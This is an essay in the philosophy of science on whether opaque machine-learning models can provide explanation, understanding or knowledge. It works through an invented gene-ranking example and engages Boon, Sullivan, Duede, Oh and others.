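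An explanation of the recurring fever in malaria gives its cause. The parasites multiply inside red blood cells and burst out of them together about every 48 hours, and the body reacts with a fever.

Understanding is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about how it relates to explanation. Here it means grasping an explanation well enough to use it to answer new questions. Someone who understands the fever can work out that a drug that kills the parasites in the blood should stop it, and that a related parasite with a 72-hour cycle should cause a fever every third day. A doctor who knows only that the fever comes on Mondays and Wednesdays can't work out either.

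### A gene at the top of a list

An invented example helps show which of these an opaque model can provide. Suppose biologists want to find the genes that a tumour's cells need to divide. They have switched off 2,000 genes one at a time and found that 40 of them, or 2 percent, are necessary. They train a neural network on these results and everything on record about each gene, then use it to rank the 18,000 untested genes. In trials on held-out genes, 30 percent of the highest-scoring genes were necessary. Gene G ranks first among the untested genes.

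| What happens | What the biologists learn | Does it rest on the network? |
|---|---|---|
| The network ranks G first | G has about a 30 percent chance of being necessary | Yes |
| They switch G off in randomly chosen dishes, and only those cells stop dividing | These cells need G in order to divide | No |
| They find that G's protein unwinds DNA so that the cell can copy it | Why the cells need G | No |
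| They work out how the network scored G | Why G came first | Yes, but this is knowledge about the network |

At the first step nobody knows that G is necessary, since the odds are still more than two to one against it, but the biologists do know that it is worth testing. If they test the top 100 genes, they should find about 30 necessary ones, compared with 2 among 100 genes picked at random. They don't know that the cells need G until they have done the experiment, and they can't explain why until they have studied the protein.

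The network did not know about G first, because a score that is right 30 percent of the time isn't knowledge for a machine or a person. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) discusses the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who proposed a notion of "machine knowledge" for what computers can find and people may be unable to interpret. It would be more plausible to say the network had such knowledge if it were almost always right.

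### Three arguments that opaque models can't explain

Andrews quotes three arguments to this effect and objects that they all assume machine learning works without theory. The gene case affects each argument differently.

Boon's argument is the most sweeping. She says scientists build ordinary models from theories, laws and mechanisms, while machine learning needs none of these. She concludes that "opaque data-models do not tell us anything meaningful about the world", and that machine learning and "real science" therefore don't compete. But the biologists learned from the ranking that G was about fifteen times as likely to be necessary as an untested gene picked at random, which is information about the world and was useful to them. Boon could answer that only information about mechanisms is meaningful, but the experiment on G didn't reveal a mechanism either, and it would be odd to exclude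 that experiment from real science.

Boge follows the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that a model can explain only if scientists construct it under the principles of a theory they find intelligible. A computer simulation meets this condition because its builders begin with a conception of the thing they are simulating. The builders of a deep learning model begin only with a conception of the data, so Boge considers the model "conceptually too poor to provide an understanding of underlying mechanisms".

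This is true of the gene network, which has no concept of unwinding DNA. That did little harm, because the biologists had the concept and supplied it at the third step. Boge expects the worst difficulties in exploratory research. Suppose a network sorts tumours into two groups that nobody had distinguished before, and patients in one group live twice as long. Doctors can confirm the difference on new patients, but they don't know what the tumours in a group have in common, so they don't know which experiment to do next. Boge is right that this would be a serious obstacle. It need not be permanent, since biologists worked with Mendel's hereditary factors for decades before they knew what the factors were made of.

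Sanja Srećković, Andrea Berber and Nenad Filipović argue that traditional statisticians begin with assumptions about causes and test them, while machine learning makes no assumptions about the mechanism behind the data. Its predictions, they conclude, lack the "theoretical backup" that would let scientists interpret the correlations causally. They expect the spread of machine learning to change science.

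The first step of the gene case fits this description, but the contrast is too sharp. A regression doesn't come with a causal interpretation either, as the agronomist found when her precise estimate for nitrogen turned out to be twice the real effect. The biologists did establish a cause at the second step, through an experiment that required no theory of what G does. Whether Srećković and colleagues' prediction about science comes true depends on how many researchers stop after the first step. Some will have good reason to stop there because they need only a forecast.

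### The missing link

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the real obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty, or weak evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, and that the focus on opacity is misplaced.

Sullivan begins with a transparent model, the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin on a checkerboard represent people of two races. If more than 70 percent of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though a coin can be in the minority without moving. The model shows how segregation could arise from fairly mild preferences, without institutional racism. She calls this a how-possibly explanation. To explain why a real city is segregated, researchers need evidence that its residents move for this reason, and for many years nobody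 had any. Researchers would need this evidence whether Schelling used coins or a computer program. Similarly, a climate scientist can use a program that calculates factorials without knowing which of several methods it uses, provided the answers are right.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- **Melanoma.** One network identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already knew that the look of a mole is related to cancer, so the link is strong. The network learned mostly from white skin, which limits what anyone can learn from it to that group.
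- **Deep Patient.** This network predicts many diseases from medical records. It did badly on diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. Its builders suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a record of the test says little about the patient. The network seems to have learned partly about doctors' decisions and only partly about disease.
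- **Sexual orientation.** The third network compared photographs of two people from dating websites, one gay and one straight. Given five pictures of each person, it told them apart with an accuracy of 91 percent for men and 83 percent for women. Its builders took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face. But many of the features the network used were cultural, such as grooming and the way people pose for a profile. Sullivan concludes that it explains nothing about the origins of sexual orientation.

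This comparison varies the link while keeping opacity about the same, so it shows that the link matters, by the method of difference that Pietsch recommends. To show that opacity is harmless, Sullivan would also need to compare models that differ in opacity but have equally good links.

The last example also suggests that the two problems are connected. People could see that the link was poor because they had some idea which features the network was using. If the network had been completely opaque, its accuracy might have looked like support for the hormone theory. Ratti describes a similar problem in medical imaging, where a network can identify cancer from non-medical information accidentally left in the images. Such shortcuts are hard to anticipate because the features a network uses often don't match any human concept. Finding out what a model uses is therefore one of the main ways to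 check its link to the world.

Sullivan also holds that a model continues to explain after researchers have established the link. This is plausible for Schelling's checkerboard, which contains the mechanism, but less so for the gene network. Once the biologists know what G's protein does, they could delete the network and their explanation would lose nothing. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026), a reply to Sullivan, treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe how something behaves without giving the mechanism. That seems a better description of the gene network.

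### Discovery without justification

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) gives the account that best fits the gene case. Philosophers since Hans Reichenbach in the 1930s have distinguished between how scientists arrive at an idea and how they justify it. Duede argues that opacity is a problem only if scientists treat a network's output as a finding. If they use it as a hint and justify the resulting idea by other means, they don't need to know how the network works.

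His best example is from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot by its geometry, using quantities such as volume, and also by algebra, using numbers such as the signature. They suspected a connection between the two but had no clear idea of what it was. The steps were as follows:

1. The researchers trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities. It was right 78 percent of the time, while guessing would have succeeded about 25 percent of the time, so there was probably something to find.
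2. They measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input. Three quantities mattered most, and all three came from two measurements known as the longitudinal translation λ and the meridional translation μ.
3. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the real part of λ/μ, which they called the slope, and conjectured how it was related to the signature.
4. They constructed unusual knots that violated the conjecture, and revised it.
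5. They proved the revised version, which says that for some constant c and every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) × inj(K)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume and inj is the injectivity radius, another geometric quantity. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so doubts about the network don't affect whether the theorem is true. The second step is a simple kind of interpretation, so a critic could say the researchers needed some transparency after all. Duede replies that they could have found the same three quantities by trying combinations of inputs and seeing which predicted best.

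His second example is weaker. Geophysicists trained a neural network to predict where an earthquake's aftershocks will occur. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.85 and the existing theory scored 0.583. The researchers then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three of them, all related to stress in the rock, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Duede says that this greatly improved the theory of aftershocks. But in 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a logistic regression with two parameters predicted aftershocks as well as the network did. Researchers did learn from the network that the old theory was poor, but they could have learned this from a model simple enough to read.

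Duede's argument applies only to ideas that scientists go on to test. A model's opacity is harmless for those ideas, but it can do damage when scientists drop an idea because the model ranks it low. In the gene case, about 360 of the 18,000 untested genes should be necessary. If the biologists test only the top 100, they will find about 30 of these and miss about 330. Suppose the network gives low scores to genes that few people have studied, because little is on record about them. Nobody will test those genes, so no experiment will correct the mistake. The knowledge that G is necessary doesn't depend on the network, but any belief that the low-ranking genes are unimportant does.

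Scientists also often use a network's output directly. Duede mentions protein folding as a case where the prediction is itself the finding. A biologist who relies on a structure from AlphaFold without checking it in the laboratory needs some reason to believe it.

### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Oh defends post-hoc methods, which explain an opaque model after it has been trained. Rudin objects that these explanations only approximate the model. Oh answers that a readable model also only approximates the world, and that scientists have always learned from simplifications as long as they knew where the simplifications departed from the truth. Post-hoc methods can therefore suggest hypotheses, which scientists then have to test.

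The main example is a 2024 study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues. They trained networks to recognise the disease in images of pancreas tissue and used several methods to see which parts of the images the networks relied on. Research on diabetes has concentrated on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied more on two other types of cell and on nerve structures. The methods also highlighted fat cells. Klein's team then measured the tissue directly and found that in patients with diabetes the islets (the clusters of cells that make insulin and other hormones) were closer to fat cells. The difference remained after they allowed for age, sex and body mass.

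This is Duede's pattern with one more step, because an explanation of the network suggested what to measure. That explanation didn't have to be accurate, because the measurements would support the finding about fat cells equally well if the network had been using something else. For the same reason, the success isn't evidence that post-hoc methods describe networks correctly. To show that these methods are a good source of hypotheses, somebody would have to compare how often their suggestions pass testing with how often those from experts or simple statistics do. Oh admits to relying mainly on this one case. The biologists also still lack an explanation for the finding, since fat cells might damage the islets, or the disease might bring the two closer together.

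### Whether a good track record is knowledge

So far the network has been right about only 30 percent of the genes it ranks highest. Suppose it improves until 990 of the last 1,000 genes it flagged have proved necessary. Before doing any experiment, a biologist now believes that the next gene it flags is necessary too. If she is right, does she know that the gene is necessary?

Oh distinguishes internalists, who say that a belief is justified only if the person can give reasons for it, from externalists, who say that a reliable process can justify a belief even if the person can't explain how the process works. Reliabilism, the main externalist theory, implies that the biologist knows that the gene is necessary. She can also give internalists a good reason for her belief, 990 successes out of 1,000, even though she can't say what makes the gene necessary. Both sides can therefore agree that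 she knows that it is necessary without having to say that she knows why.

Duede is stricter, saying that a track record usually isn't enough evidence for most disciplines. Whether it is enough depends on the discipline and on how serious a mistake would be. Meteorologists judge forecasts mainly by their record, but a company would be foolish to develop a drug against a gene that nobody had tested.

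A well-known problem for reliabilism, and a more important one here, is that the reliability of a process depends on how one describes it. The network may be right 99 percent of the time about tumours like this one and 40 percent of the time about tumours in general. Google Flu Trends was reliable if one counted only ordinary winters. In April 2009 its users needed to know whether the new outbreak was similar enough to those winters for its estimates to be reliable, and they couldn't learn that from its record.

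Juan Durán's version of the theory, which Oh calls computational reliabilism, offers some help. Durán lists three kinds of evidence that an algorithm is reliable:

- how well people designed, built and maintained it
- whether it implements accepted scientific theories and experts have assessed it
- whether scientific communities have come to accept it

Some of this evidence could give a reason to trust the algorithm in conditions where it has no track record yet. The second kind partly relies on theory, so working out where a model is reliable may require the theory that the model did not use. The third kind is the weakest, because a community can be wrong.

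### What explanation adds to prediction

Even if reliable prediction is knowledge, science might aim at more. Realists think it aims at true theories about what exists. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) contrasts this with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that the aim is "empirical adequacy". A theory is empirically adequate if its claims about observable things are true, whether or not the unobservable things it mentions exist. Van Fraassen still considers theories and explanations useful.

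In *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism* (2017), the statistician Giles Hooker and the philosopher Cliff Hooker consider the more radical position that science doesn't need theories at all. They call the output of an uninterpreted model a "naked prediction", because it comes with no account of what the numbers represent. They say that if science should also provide explanations, those explanations must add something of value that naked predictions lack.

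They consider several possible advantages of explanation over prediction alone and find none decisive. A physicist who knows the force that holds our solar system together can apply it to any other. A defender of prediction without explanation replies that a learning algorithm with the relevant data would predict the other system as well. A theory that unites two fields gives a deeper picture of the world, but an algorithm could learn all the same relations between inputs and outputs. They see one possible exception in systems whose behaviour changes abruptly because of differences so small that a computer has to round them off, but they don't consider this argument final. They conclude that the most compelling reason to want explanations is that people value knowing what the world is like for its own sake.

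This concedes too much, because the reply works only if the algorithm already has data on the new case, and explanations are most useful when no such data exist. Vafa and colleagues' network predicted orbits almost perfectly but did badly when it had to estimate forces from a few examples. By contrast, biologists who know that G's protein unwinds DNA can predict that a drug that blocks this protein will stop the tumour cells from dividing, even if no such drug exists yet and their data contain nothing like it. Explanations therefore have practical value whether or not anyone enjoys having them.

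Hooker and Hooker also ask who has to find a model intelligible. They imagine that Newton couldn't work out the law of gravity and used machine learning instead. He might have got hundreds of pages of numerical relations that the machine could use but he couldn't. Then they imagine a Martian who claims to be comfortable with those pages, and leave open whether the Martian has an interpretable model.

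If understanding is the ability to answer new questions, then the Martian understands gravity if it can use the pages, without collecting more data, to work out how far a spring will stretch on the Moon or how to send a rocket there. The length of its version of the law doesn't matter. If it can only continue the orbits in the original data, it doesn't understand gravity, and neither would a person who could do no more than that with a one-line formula. So a model can be opaque to us but not to someone else. Humphreys' definition of opacity, which Ratti quotes, allows for this because it makes opacity relative to a particular thinker at a particular time.

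### Illusions of understanding

People are poor judges of how much they understand. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked volunteers to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out how each one worked. Most then lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

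In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warned in *Nature* that AI could produce the same illusion in scientists. A researcher with an accurate model of a phenomenon may mistake the model's success for her own understanding. Messeri and Crockett also describe two other illusions. Scientists may believe that they are exploring every hypothesis when they explore only those that suit AI tools, or that the tools are neutral when they reflect their data and their makers. Both authors fear that scientists will produce more research while understanding less.

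The first two illusions could both arise in the gene case. The biologists might study how the network scored G and feel they understood the tumour, when they had only learned about the network. They might also think they had searched all 18,000 genes, when they had tested only 100. Oh reports a warning from Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues that explanations of medical AI can give doctors false confidence. Oh replies that human experts also give confident explanations of judgements they can't fully account for. That is true, but it is a reason to test the experts' explanations as well as those of the AI.

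There is more evidence that research is narrowing than that scientists overestimate what they understand. In a 2026 *Nature* study of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, Qianyue Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by nearly 5 percent with the adoption of AI. The difference in output is a correlation, and ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. The narrower range of topics fits Messeri and Crockett's concern about unexplored hypotheses, but it doesn't show that scientists overestimate their understanding. To test that with Rozenblit and Keil's method, researchers would rate how well they understand a phenomenon that their model predicts, explain it in writing without the model, and then rate their understanding again.
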